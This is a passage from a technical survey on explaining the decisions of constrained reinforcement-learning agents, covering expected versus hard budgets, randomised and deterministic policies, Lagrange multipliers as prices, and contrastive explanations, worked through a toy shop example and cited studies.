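These ties also show how an expected budget makes states depend on each other. Suppose the first customer is worth 10 and the second is worth 4. The agent may serve the second with probability 0.4 if its policy refuses every first customer worth 4. If the policy also serves those with probability 0.4, the average cost rises to 1.4 and exceeds the limit. So the right action depends on how the agent would have treated a first customer worth 4, even though the first customer in this episode was worth 10.

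The right choice for one kind of customer also depends on how often other kinds arrive. If 60% of customers were worth 10, instead of half, serving them would use up the whole budget of 1.2, and the agent should refuse every customer worth 4.

An unconstrained agent's choice depends on what may still happen, but under an expected budget it also depends on what could have happened and didn't. This breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds for ordinary MDPs. Under that principle, whatever state an optimal policy has led to, the rest of the policy is optimal for an agent starting from that state. Explaining an action as the one with the highest expected reward relies on this principle, because it lets us judge the action by considering only what may happen next.

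The principle fails when we return to an expected budget of 1 and let the agent replan after the first customer with whatever budget is left. If it has served a 10, it has nothing left and refuses a second 10, which the original policy would have served. If it has refused a 4, it still has 1 unit and serves anyone, even a second 4, which the original policy would have refused. Replanning therefore produces the hard-budget policy, and the average reward falls from 10 to 8.5.

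The best policy can also depend on where the episode begins. With an expected budget of 1.2, a shop that opens only for the second customer should serve everyone, since one customer uses at most 1 of it, but a shop that opens for both can serve only a fraction of the 4s.

Dolgov and Durfee prove that this can also happen when the limit is on the equipment a company can own. A truck costs 2, a forklift costs 3 and a mechanic costs 4, and the company can spend 8, so it can afford any two but not all three. Delivering appliances pays better than delivering furniture, but it requires the forklift and wears the truck out faster. A company that starts with a truck in good condition should get a forklift, deliver appliances and have the truck serviced after the first year, so that it never breaks down. A company that starts with a broken truck needs the mechanic, so it can't afford the forklift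 and has to deliver furniture once the truck is repaired.

Each policy is the only best one for its own starting point, so no policy is best for both. Two companies with equally sound trucks may therefore be right to make different deliveries, because one of them once had a breakdown. Dolgov and Durfee's limit applies to owning equipment rather than using up a budget, and they show that policies under it never need to be random. They describe the dependence on the starting state as already well known for limits on expected cost, citing Kallenberg (1983). In both cases, this dependence arises because the state doesn't include the resource, so the agent can't choose the best action for each state separately.

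### A rover that drives into the rocks

An expected budget can produce behaviour that looks plainly wrong. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks in which the agent can't see its state directly and has to rely on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. In the paper's example, a rover must pass through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but may be rocky, and rocks cause 10 units of damage to the wheels. The expected damage must not exceed 5.

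Before the rover uses its sensor, tunnel A is as likely to be rocky as not. The sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected damage in tunnel A is 8 after a rocky reading and 2 after a clear one. Both readings are equally likely, so a rover that takes tunnel A whatever the reading has an expected damage of exactly 5. In a simplified version of the task, this policy earns 12, while choosing tunnel B from the outset earns 10. The best policy therefore sends the rover into tunnel A even after a rocky reading, when the expected damage is 8 and a safer tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction", and it happens in half of all runs.

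The decision after a rocky reading is acceptable only because a clear reading leads to so little damage. If the expected damage after a clear reading were 4 instead of 2, the average would be 6. The rover could then no longer take tunnel A after every rocky reading, even though the rocky tunnel would be no more dangerous than before.

Whether the behaviour is wrong depends on what the average represents. A company that runs hundreds of rovers and pays for all their wheels from one account might want this policy. With only one rover, no other runs can make up for the damage. The explanation "the average is within the limit" is true in both cases, but it should satisfy only the company with many rovers.

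Ho and colleagues propose applying the limit at every point the agent can reach, and not only at the start. For every possible history $h_t$ of actions and observations up to step $t$, they require

$$W(h_t)+\gamma^{t}\,V_C^{\pi}(b_t)\le d,$$

where $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost of the actions taken so far, $b_t$ is the current belief and $V_C^{\pi}(b_t)$ is the expected cost still to come. After a rocky reading the left side is 0 + 8 for a rover that means to take tunnel A, so it has to go elsewhere. The best policy now chooses tunnel B at the outset and earns 10.

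If any policy can meet this stricter requirement, then some deterministic policy is optimal. Bellman's principle also holds again, provided the state includes the belief and the remaining allowance. The agent subtracts expected costs from this allowance, not actual damage, so an unlucky rover can still suffer more than 5. The new limit is therefore stricter than an expected budget but looser than a hard one. In the shop, where the agent sees everything, the new limit would allow at most one sale per episode at a budget of 1.2 and reduce the reward from 10.8 to 8.5.

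Ho and colleagues compared their method with several others on six test problems. The most informative comparison is with CGCP, which finds near-optimal policies for the ordinary expected limit. CGCP broke the stricter limit in 36% to 75% of runs and Ho and colleagues' method never did, but CGCP earned more reward on all six problems. The gap ranged from very small (11.98 against 11.77) to large (10.78 against 6.61). CGCP only had to keep the average within the limit, so the violations don't mean that it failed, but they do show that the behaviour is common in these problems and not limited to one constructed example.

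In a larger version of the cave, the CGCP policy took the rocky tunnel 51% of the time after a rocky reading and the safer one 49% of the time, so its choice of whether to damage its wheels was effectively random. Replanning at every step was a poor remedy, because it earned less reward than the original CGCP on five of the six problems and reduced the reward on the simplified cave from 12.00 to 6.12.

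### What it costs to insist on a simple policy

There are good reasons to want a policy with no randomness. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, point out that random behaviour is hard to reproduce, and therefore hard to debug, and is unpopular in medicine. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Delgrange and colleagues also want to limit the policy's memory, because some devices have little of it. In their strictest case, the policy has no memory and takes one fixed action in each state.

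A policy that uses neither randomness nor memory is easy to read but can be very hard to find. Suppose customers come in four types, with frequencies in the ratio 3 : 5 : 6 : 7, and the owner has two objectives: to serve at least 11 customers in every 21 and to refuse at least 10. An agent that can randomise serves each customer with probability 11/21. An agent that can't randomise must find types whose numbers add up to exactly 11, here 5 and 6. With many types and large numbers, this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. Delgrange and colleagues use this construction to prove that finding a policy without randomness or memory is NP-complete even with two objectives. If the policy may use both, the time needed to find one grows only polynomially with the size of the task, as long as the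 number of objectives is fixed.

Some real tasks are manageable despite the worst case. Many of the tasks that Delgrange and colleagues tested had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ simple policies, too many to list. They still approximated the best trade-offs for models with tens of thousands of states by rewriting the problem as a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

How much reward a simple policy gives up depends on the task. In the shop at a budget of 1.2, it gives up 0.8 out of 10.8, or about 7%, but the loss can be much greater. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, by Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), has an example with two goals and a single choice among three actions. The first action reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal 2. The second reaches goal 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches goal 1. The third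 reaches each goal with probability 0.5. If we require a probability of at least 0.55 for goal 1, a deterministic policy has to take the first action, so it never reaches goal 2. Tossing a fair coin between the first and third actions meets the requirement and reaches goal 2 a quarter of the time.

Forbidding memory can also worsen a policy's performance. In a small example, Delgrange and colleagues describe a simple policy that reaches each of two goals with probability 0.7. A deterministic policy that acts differently on its first visit to one of the states reaches the first goal with certainty and the second with probability 0.8. These constructed examples show how large the loss can be but don't establish its usual size.

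A deterministic policy with memory can sometimes earn as much as a randomised one. Suppose the shop's expected budget is 1.25. A randomised policy can earn 11, while a deterministic policy that looks only at the step and the value still earns 10. A deterministic policy that remembers the first customer can also earn 11, by serving every customer worth 10 and serving a second customer worth 4 only if the first was worth 10. A 10 is followed by a 4 in a quarter of all episodes, so serving the 4 in those episodes uses exactly the extra 0.25.

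This policy is perfectly predictable, but its explanation is hardly better than one a lottery would give. If a second customer worth 4 asks why the agent refused, the answer is "because the first customer was also worth 4". That is true, and the agent would have served the second customer if the first had been different. But the opposite rule, which serves a second customer worth 4 only if the first was also worth 4, has the same average cost and reward, so the first customer's value is only a substitute for a coin flip. With a budget of 1.2, even this substitute can't use the budget exactly, because an episode has only four equally likely sequences of customers, so a deterministic policy's average cost is always a multiple of 0.25.

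One practical approach is to search only among deterministic policies and accept some loss of reward. Geibel and Wysotzki do this for efficiency and predictability. Their algorithm begins with the policy that has the lowest risk, gradually gives reward more weight, and stops before the risk exceeds the limit. In the shop, this search would jump from serving only the 10s, at a cost of 1, to serving everyone, at a cost of 2. With a budget of 1.2, it would have to settle for a reward of 10.

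McMahan gives the first general guarantee that a good deterministic policy can be found efficiently. His algorithm never exceeds the budget, and it comes as close as the user wishes to the best deterministic reward, in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the task and the precision. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The episode has a fixed maximum length.
- There is only one constraint, and its cost can be worked out step by step and state by state. Expected and hard budgets both qualify, but a limit on the probability of overspending does not.
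- For a guarantee within a fixed amount of reward, the rewards must not be too large relative to the size of the task. For a guarantee within a percentage, they must not be negative.

Polynomial time can still be long. In the version that guarantees a fixed amount, doubling the episode length multiplies the running-time bound by 128, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by 32.

The algorithm's policies are deterministic but have memory. To separate states that depend on each other, McMahan reverses the problem and looks for the policy that uses the least budget to earn a given reward. The agent keeps track of a demand, which is the average reward it still has to earn. Whenever it acts, it assigns a new demand to each state that could come next, so that the immediate reward and the average of the new demands add up to at least the old demand. The algorithm rounds the demands to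 keep their number manageable.

In the shop with a budget of 1.25, the agent could carry a demand of 7 into the second step after serving a 10, and a demand of 5 after refusing a 4. It can meet the 7 only by serving everyone, but it can meet the 5 by serving only the 10s. An explanation that cited the demand as the reason for serving or refusing a second customer worth 4 would predict the agent's behaviour perfectly. But if the two demands were swapped, the agent would earn just as much at the same average cost, and it would instead refuse a second customer worth 4 after serving a 10 and serve one after refusing a 4.

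## What the price of a constraint explains, and what it leaves out

Under an expected budget, the right choice for one customer depends on how the agent treats all the others. A price on each unit of budget removes most of this dependence. If the price is 7, the agent can serve a customer worth 10 and refuse one worth 4 without considering anyone else. This price is the multiplier λ that many algorithms adjust during training.

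### From a budget to a price

Let $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward and average cost per episode, and let $V(d)$ be the highest average reward possible with an expected budget of $d$. The Lagrangian adds the unspent budget to the reward, valued at λ per unit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)+\lambda\,(d-C(\pi))=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]+\lambda d.$$

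The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian means solving an ordinary task with no budget, in which each action earns the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$.

A policy within the budget has some budget left over or none, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, $g(\lambda)$, is therefore an upper bound on $V(d)$ for any price that isn't negative. The dual problem is to find the price with the lowest bound. In the shop, one customer worth 10 and one worth 4 arrive per episode on average, so an expected budget of 1.2 gives

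$$g(\lambda)=1.2\lambda+\max(10-\lambda,0)+\max(4-\lambda,0).$$

The bound is 14 at a price of 0 and 11.4 at a price of 7. It is lowest at a price of 4, where it equals the 10.8 that the best policy earns.

The difference between the lowest bound and the best reward is called the duality gap. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that this gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the budget, as refusing everyone does in the shop. The standard theorem for convex problems doesn't apply directly, because the reward is not a concave function of the policy. Their proof instead uses occupancy measures to show that for any two policies, there is a third whose reward and cost are the averages of theirs. This makes $V$ concave, meaning that each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than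 the one before.

That third policy may have to randomise. If we allow only deterministic policies in the shop, the best reward at a budget of 1.2 falls to 10 while the lowest bound stays at 10.8, leaving a gap of 0.8. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that we can make the gap as small as we like if the network can approximate every policy closely enough.

The zero gap gives the multiplier its meaning. Let $\lambda^*$ be the price with the lowest bound at budget $d$. The same price also gives a bound at any other budget $d'$, and the two bounds differ by $\lambda^*(d'-d)$, so

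$$V(d')\le V(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d).$$

Where $V$ has a single slope, that slope must equal $\lambda^*$. This is the envelope result, and it means that for a small increase in budget, the multiplier is the reward gained per extra unit. Raising the shop's budget from 1.2 to 1.3 adds 0.4 to the reward, which is 4 per unit. Raising it from 1.2 to 3 adds only 3.2, whereas at 4 per unit the gain would be 7.2. The inequality shows that the multiplier can overstate the benefit of a larger budget and understate the harm of a smaller one, but never the reverse.

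### Explaining a refusal by its price

With an expected budget of 1 and a price of 7, we can explain a refusal in one line. The agent refused because the sale would have earned 4, less than the unit's price. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for choosing whom to treat. A person receives treatment if the benefit exceeds the cost multiplied by the budget's price, with an adjustment to the benefit if the programme must also reach a minimum number of people. When actions have later consequences, the agent has to compare them by their total future reward minus λ times their total future cost.

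An explanation can leave out the budget when the constraint's price is zero. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) notes that the optimal multiplier is zero if even the most expensive policy stays within budget, because the task is then an ordinary MDP.

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) interprets multipliers this way for a question-answering system. Three cooperating agents collect facts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by labelled links called edges, and pass them to a language model. Each edge edit, each step (a stand-in for latency) and each token of selected text has its own price. The agent that edits the graph scores each possible edit and makes it only if the score exceeds the price. The paper interprets the price of a step as the accuracy the system would gain if it could take one more step on average,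 and interprets the other two prices similarly.

They support this interpretation with a proof sketch based on the envelope theorem, but none of their reported experiments compares a price with the accuracy gained from a larger budget. With a latency budget of 0.7, their method met the constraints 34% of the time, against 12% for a version without prices, but its average latency cost was 0.738, which is over budget. The training rule keeps raising the price while the average is over budget, so the latency price had probably not settled. They report multipliers of 0.004, against 0.001 for a rival method, and take the higher figure as a sign of stronger constraint learning, but a higher price isn't necessarily more accurate.

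In another of their experiments, keeping the prices fixed during training instead of adjusting them lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 84.6% and made the system use 15% more edges. This supports the training method, but it doesn't test whether a price predicts how much a larger budget would improve accuracy. To test that, we could raise the latency budget slightly, train again and check whether accuracy rises by the predicted amount. Another difficulty is that the edge score combines features such as text similarity, so a one-point gain in score may not correspond to a one-point gain in accuracy.

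Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, checks a learned price more closely, on a task small enough to solve exactly. A factory chooses how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy, under a limit on its expected carbon emissions. The exact price of that limit is 1.20 of profit per ton. An agent that learned by trial and error settled on 1.40, about 17% too high, with almost no variation across ten training runs. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that a learned price is correct.

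In this factory, however, the exact price also predicts the effect of large changes in the budget. The budget of 31.35 tons is 30% of what the unconstrained counterpart emits, so removing the limit would allow about 73 more tons. At 1.20 per ton, this should raise profit from 186.4 to about 274, and the true figure is 273. The same kind of prediction was badly wrong in the shop, and only a calculation at several budgets can show which case applies.

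### A correct price that leaves the choice open

With an expected budget of 1.2, the shop's price is exactly 4. A customer worth 10 nets 6 after the price, and a customer worth 4 nets zero. The penalised reward is therefore 6 per episode whether the agent serves customers worth 4 always, never, or with any probability in between. But never serving them leaves 0.2 of the budget unused, and always serving them uses 2, well over the limit. The price fully explains why the agent serves customers worth 10, but not how often it serves customers worth 4.

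Changing the price would not help. At a price slightly above 4, the agent refuses every 4, and at a price slightly below 4, it serves them all. To get the right policy, we also have to require that the average cost be exactly 1.2. An explanation therefore has to mention the budget as well as the price, for example "a sale to you is worth exactly what it costs, and the budget has room for one such sale in five".

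Whenever the best policy has to randomise, the price of the constraint leaves some of the agent's choices unexplained. Choosing at random between two actions can maximise the penalised reward only if both actions do equally well, so the price cannot explain why the agent took one rather than the other. People most need an explanation in these states, because the agent acts differently in identical situations.

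At a budget of exactly 1, the difficulty is reversed. Any price strictly between 4 and 10 makes the agent serve the 10s and refuse the 4s, which is the right policy, but nothing determines which price to report. (Prices of 4 and 10 also give the lowest bound, but they produce ties.) The reward has a kink at this budget, because each unit below 1 serves a customer worth 10 and each unit above 1 serves a customer worth 4. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) treats such problems with directional derivatives, which measure the rate of change in one direction at a time. We should report both rates for the shop, since a price of 7 separates the customers correctly but equals neither the owner's gain from an extra unit of budget nor the loss from one unit less.

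Two training runs could end with prices of 5 and 9 and identical behaviour. The prices would then seem to imply different decisions about a customer worth 6, whom neither agent has encountered. Neither price is enough to decide, because the right choice depends on which customers the new ones replace. If a few customers worth 6 replaced customers worth 4, the 10s would still use up the whole budget and the agent should refuse the 6s. If they replaced customers worth 10, there would be budget to spare and the agent should serve them. The agent's training therefore doesn't support the claim "We would have accepted anything above 7".

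Some penalties can't be read as prices, because changing their size doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, study agents that must reach a target without entering forbidden states, such as collisions. For systems without noise, they prove that the agent learns the right policy if the penalty for a violation exceeds the reward for reaching the target and the weight on control cost is small enough. Under these conditions, with a reward of 10, penalties of 11 and 1,000 lead to the same optimal policy. Reading the penalty for collisions as a price would wrongly suggest that an agent trained with the larger one gives avoiding them a much higher priority.

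### Tasks that no fixed weighting of rewards solves

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the price explains nothing about the agent's actions. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can do this by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability everywhere, so it spends a third of its time in each place.

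We can replace the two requirements with weights, so that a step at the base earns 1 and a step at the sites earns $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two sites. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. The only weights left to consider are $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$. Every step then earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including both the right one and staying at one site forever.

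The duality gap is still zero here, because with both weights at 1 the bound is 1/3, which is the largest share of time the agent can spend at the base. Each weight is also the correct price for its constraint, since lowering one site's requirement by 1 percentage point frees 1 point for the base. But duality doesn't guarantee that optimising with these weights will produce a policy that solves the constrained task. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove only that every optimal policy for the constrained task is also optimal under the right weights, and the reverse can fail. They argue that such cases must be common, because constrained tasks often need a randomised policy.

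Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multipliers after training. During training, the agent receives the multipliers as part of its state and learns to act under many different values. In use, it acts under the current multipliers for a short period, and the system then raises the multiplier of any site that received too little time and lowers that of any site that received too much.

We can do the same in the shop with a budget of 1.2. After each day, the price changes by half the difference between that day's sales and 1.2. Suppose the price starts at 3.9 on Monday. The agent serves everyone and sells 2 units, so the price rises to 4.3. On Tuesday two customers worth 4 arrive. The agent refuses both and the price falls to 3.7, so on Wednesday it serves everyone again. In the long run the agent serves everyone on 20% of days and earns 10.8 on average, without making any random choices.

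This explains a refusal much better than a lottery does. The shop can tell a customer refused on Tuesday that it had recently sold more than its budget allows. Unlike the first customer's value when it merely replaces a coin flip, overspending is a real reason for the refusal, because a shop that instead served 4s only after overspending would overspend more and more. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. An explanation of each action should therefore include the multiplier's current value, just as it should include the remaining budget under a hard limit.

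If rewards are bounded, some policy exceeds every requirement, and the measurements in each period are representative, then the long-run averages provably meet every requirement and the reward comes within a set distance of the best possible. Smaller price adjustments reduce that distance. In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements. But the proof covers only long-run averages, so it doesn't guarantee that a shop open for a single day would meet its requirements.

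### Prices that are still moving when training stops

Most systems stop adjusting the multiplier after training and keep the last policy, so an explanation would naturally cite the last multiplier. This works if both have settled, as the multiplier did in Rawat's factory. It doesn't work in the shop with a budget of 1.2 if the agent always maximises the penalised reward, because the multiplier keeps crossing 4 and the policy switches each time. Depending on when training stops, the shop gets an agent that either refuses every 4 or exceeds its budget.

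Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this switching in the task with the base and two sites. They used a primal-dual method, which alternates small updates to the policy and the multipliers. The behaviour was right on average over all of training, but no single policy was close to right. The same four researchers had argued in their 2019 paper on the duality gap that such methods converge to the optimal solution under mild conditions. In their later paper, they warn that we cannot, in general, stop the method at some point and assume the current policy is nearly optimal.

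The last price may not match the last policy. In one run of 400,000 episodes, the weight of the first site passed 1 after about 382,000, which meant the agent should stay there. The policy began to stay only after about 390,000, because it had to relearn its behaviour. If training had stopped between those points, the final weight would have favoured staying, but the final policy would not have stayed. Before citing a learned price, a developer should therefore plot its recent values and check that the policy takes the actions it favours.

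### The price of one more unit under a hard budget

An agent with a hard budget needs a different price at each step. Let $V_t(b)$ be the highest average reward from step $t$ onwards with $b$ units left. Using one unit now means continuing with $b-1$ units instead of $b$, so the local price is

$$\lambda_t(b)=V_{t+1}(b)-V_{t+1}(b-1).$$

In the shop with one unit, this is 7 − 0 = 7 at the first step, which is the opportunity cost of a sale, and 0 at the second, because nothing follows. "The sale earned 4 and the unit was priced at 7" is therefore an exact account of why the agent refuses a first customer worth 4. Here 7 is the only price that fits, whereas it was one of many under the expected budget of 1. Once the stock is gone, the agent cannot serve anyone and there is no unit left to price.

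A second unit of stock before opening would raise the average reward from 8.5 to 14, so it is worth 5.5. The owner can use this number to decide whether to order more stock, but it does not explain why the agent turned away a customer.

*Dynamic Lagrange Multipliers in a Non-concave Utility Framework* (2026) develops a similar idea for investors. Its multiplier depends on the time and the investor's current wealth and equals the value of a little more wealth at that moment.

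Local prices also explain decisions that change back and forth as the budget grows, which no single price could do. In the shop example, the first customer will pay 3 for one unit and the second will pay 5 for two. With 1 unit in stock, the price of selling it to the first customer is 0, because one unit is useless to the second, so the agent sells. With 2 units the price is 5, because the sale would lose the second customer, so the agent refuses. With 3 units there is enough stock for both customers, so the price is 0 again and the agent sells.

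To calculate these prices, we need a value for every level of the remaining budget. An agent that receives its budget as an input may already have learned these values, but the difference between two learned estimates can be inaccurate even when each estimate is fairly good.

### Separate estimates of reward and cost

Many training methods learn separate estimates of future reward and future cost. Rawat describes this for a widely used algorithm, and Zhao and colleagues' system has one estimate for answering correctly and three for its limited resources. Keeping the estimates separate lets a person see what an action is expected to gain and use before they are combined, so the explanation doesn't depend on the price being right.

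The table shows the exact values for a first customer worth 4 in the shop. Each figure is the average total for the episode if the agent takes the action and then follows its best policy.

| Action | Expected budget of 1: reward | Expected budget of 1: cost | Hard budget of 1: reward | Hard budget of 1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 9 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Refuse | 5 | 0.5 | 7 | 1 |

Both agents refuse this customer, but for different reasons. The agent with the expected budget gives up 4 of reward to save 1 unit for use in other episodes. The agent with the hard budget will use its unit either way, and refuses because the unit earns more at the next step. A single penalised estimate would not show this difference.

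The cost estimate alone can misleadingly suggest that the agent refused a customer to stay within its limit. Under the expected budget, serving the first customer leads to an average cost of 1.5, which is above the limit of 1, whether that customer is worth 4 or 10. The agent refuses the customer worth 4 but serves the one worth 10 because the same extra unit earns more reward.

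## Explaining by comparison with what the agent would otherwise have done

A contrastive explanation compares the consequences of the agent's action or policy with those of an alternative, called the foil. A customer who asks why the shop refused a sale, for example, usually has an alternative in mind already. For an agent with a budget, a natural foil is what it would have done without one. Other foils keep the budget but change the action, or loosen the budget slightly, and these can lead to different explanations of the same refusal.

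### Turning a question into a foil

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, show how to build a foil from a user's question. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it went up and then right, instead of going right until it met a wall. The method has three steps:

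1. Add a bonus to the learned Q-values for the actions the user asked about. The bonus is large enough to make the agent prefer them near its current state, and it fades with distance, so the foil gradually returns to the learned policy.
2. Simulate both policies with a model of how the environment responds.
3. Translate the results into concepts the user knows, such as being next to a trap, and report those that occur under one policy and not the other.

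With a budget, the simulation also has to track how much of it the foil uses. Suppose the shop's agent has a hard budget of 1 and refuses a first customer worth 4. If the foil sells to this customer, it earns 4 and has nothing left for the second, whereas the agent earns 7 on average by waiting. If the simulation didn't track the stock, the foil could sell again at the second step and would earn 11 on average, so the agent's refusal would look like a mistake.

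Forcing the sale while keeping the budget also separates the two reasons for a refusal. If the agent refused because of opportunity cost, the sale is possible but earns less than refusing, whereas if the stock is gone, the sale is impossible.

### What removing the budget isolates

The unconstrained counterpart faces the same states, actions and rewards as the agent but has no budget. If we could solve both tasks exactly, and each had only one best policy, every difference between the policies would be due to the budget. In the shop, the counterpart serves everyone, so the budget explains every refusal. A hard budget of 1 costs the owner 5.5 per episode. The comparison also shows which decisions the budget doesn't change. For example, both policies serve a first customer worth 10, so an explanation of that sale needn't mention the stock.

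Using a policy trained without the budget as the foil requires training a second policy, which can take as long as training the first. If the budget limits collisions, training without it may be acceptable only in simulation. The second policy can also behave too differently from the first to be a useful comparison. A drone with an unlimited battery would never return to charge, so comparing a real drone with it shows that the real drone returns because of its battery, but not why it returned now rather than five minutes later. Comparing it with a drone that has a slightly larger battery would be more informative.

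The most serious problem is that two training runs can produce different policies for reasons other than the budget. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through either of two equally good corridors. The constrained agent may learn to use the left one while its counterpart learns to use the right, although the budget has nothing to do with the choice. Two agents with the same budget can also differ this way. In the shop, for example, many policies tie at an expected budget of 1.2.

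If the agent receives its budget as an input, a second training run isn't needed. But a very large number representing "no budget" may lie far outside the training range, and the network's output is then weak evidence of what a real unconstrained agent would do.

### Using a budget to find the foil

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, use budgets in the explanation even though their agent has none. The agent is a delivery robot that minimises a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, which depends on how much it drives through private areas. To explain its route, the method looks for a better value of each objective in turn. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected value of objective $i$ under the robot's policy $\pi$. The foil for that objective solves

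$$\min_{\pi'}\ \sum_{j\ne i}k_jJ_j(\pi')+k'_iJ_i(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi')\le J_i(\pi)-\delta_i,$$

where the $k_j$ are the robot's own weights (with the objectives suitably scaled), $k'_i$ is a small weight, and $\delta_i$ is the improvement required. In other words, the foil is the best policy with a budget on objective $i$. If no policy improves that objective, the explanation says that the robot's value is already the best possible.

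If $\delta_i$ is tiny, the foil may be almost identical to the robot's own route, and if $\delta_i$ is too large, there may be no route that meets the target. The method can therefore treat the target as a soft limit, penalizing a foil that misses it but still accepting the foil if it improves on the robot's route. Sukkerd and colleagues also require deterministic foils, because these are easier to describe and the robot makes each delivery only once.

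A template turns the comparison into words, such as "The robot could arrive 5 minutes sooner by another route, but it would expect 0.4 more collisions, and it judged that the time saved was not worth the extra collisions."

For an agent with a budget, the last part of this template can be false. Suppose the shop has an expected budget of 1.2 units and earns 10.8. One deterministic foil serves every customer worth 10 and every first customer worth 4, which earns 1.2 more and uses 0.3 more units. The agent can't choose this foil because its average use would exceed the budget, not because the extra reward is worth less than the extra units. At the budget's price of 4 per unit, the two are worth exactly the same. A second foil refuses every customer worth 4, which saves 0.2 units but earns 0.8 less. Together the two foils explain why the agent serves some customers worth 4 and refuses others.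 Serving every first customer worth 4 would exceed the budget, and serving none would leave part of it unused.

### A battery that the comparison leaves out

Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, let the user draw the foil, an alternative path, on a map. Their agent searches a grid for a missing person whose location it doesn't know. It also earns smaller rewards for visiting cells of interest and must keep enough battery to return to its starting point. The method compares the agent's policy with the user's path by their feature expectations, which measure how often each outcome occurs on average, with later outcomes counting for less.

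In one case the battery holds 12 units. The user wonders why the agent ignored the most valuable cell of interest, in the upper right, and draws a path to it. The battery is too small for that path, so the simulation cuts the path short.

| What happens | Reward | Agent's policy | User's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the upper-right cell | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits the second cell of interest | 1 | 0.202 | 0 |
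| Visits the third cell of interest | 1 | 0.354 | 0.684 |
| Finds the missing person | 100 | 0.550 | 0.241 |
| Reaches the battery limit | 0 | 0.346 | 0.559 |

Multiplying each figure by its reward gives the agent's policy a value of about 55.6 and the user's path about 24.8. This is a good reason to prefer the agent's policy, but it doesn't answer the user's question. Neither policy reaches the upper-right cell, so the comparison shows no difference there. The battery can't appear in the reward breakdown because its weight is zero. The last row shows that the user's path reaches the battery limit more often, but not that the battery makes the cell unreachable.

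Kraske and colleagues had to add domain knowledge to explain that the battery makes the cell unreachable for both policies. A different foil could have supplied this explanation. If we simulated the user's path again with a larger battery and the agent reached the cell, we would know that the battery had been the obstacle and how much too small it was.

Their other case shows why the comparison has to use averages. Once the agent had found the person, the user could see that a more direct path would have been better, and on that run it would have earned 334 against the agent's 270. Averaged over all the places where the person might have been, though, the agent's policy scores 0.731 for finding the person and the user's path only 0.296. Part of this advantage arises because the foil is a path drawn in advance, which can't respond to what the agent sees on the way. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge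 that people's own plans would change with new information.

The shop has the same problem of hindsight. If the agent refuses a first customer worth 4 and the second is also worth 4, it has gained nothing by waiting. The refusal was still right, because the second customer might have been worth 10.

### Keeping the two policies close

Differences unrelated to the budget would matter less if the foil had to stay close to the agent's policy. Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) offer a way to do this in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*. They start from a policy that the user already knows and maximise reward subject to a limit on the average number of times per episode that the new policy departs from it. This is a CMDP in which each departure has a cost of 1 and the budget limits how much the user has to relearn.

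A separate procedure describes the changes by looking for states where the two policies take different actions that lead to different next states, and grouping those states with short rules. It then estimates how the changes affect outcomes the user cares about, and reports the effect as unknown if it can't be determined from the data.

In a navigation task, the best policy with no limit on changes differs from the familiar one in three regions. It collects more reward but spends less time in an area where the user wants the agent to stay. With a limit of two changes, the policy collects less reward but stays in that area longer. Policy iteration, a standard method that improves the policy greedily, found only the best policy and missed the intermediate ones. Yao and colleagues did not test whether people understood the shorter explanations better.

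The same idea could make the unconstrained counterpart a better foil. We would start from the constrained agent's policy, remove the budget, and allow only a limited number of changes. The robot would stay in the left corridor, because switching would use up a change for no gain. But if the limit is too tight, the foil misses real effects of the budget. In the shop with an expected budget of 1, the true counterpart makes one change per episode on average, by serving the customers worth 4. With a limit of 0.5, a deterministic foil could serve them at only one of the two steps, so the comparison would wrongly show no effect of the budget at the other.

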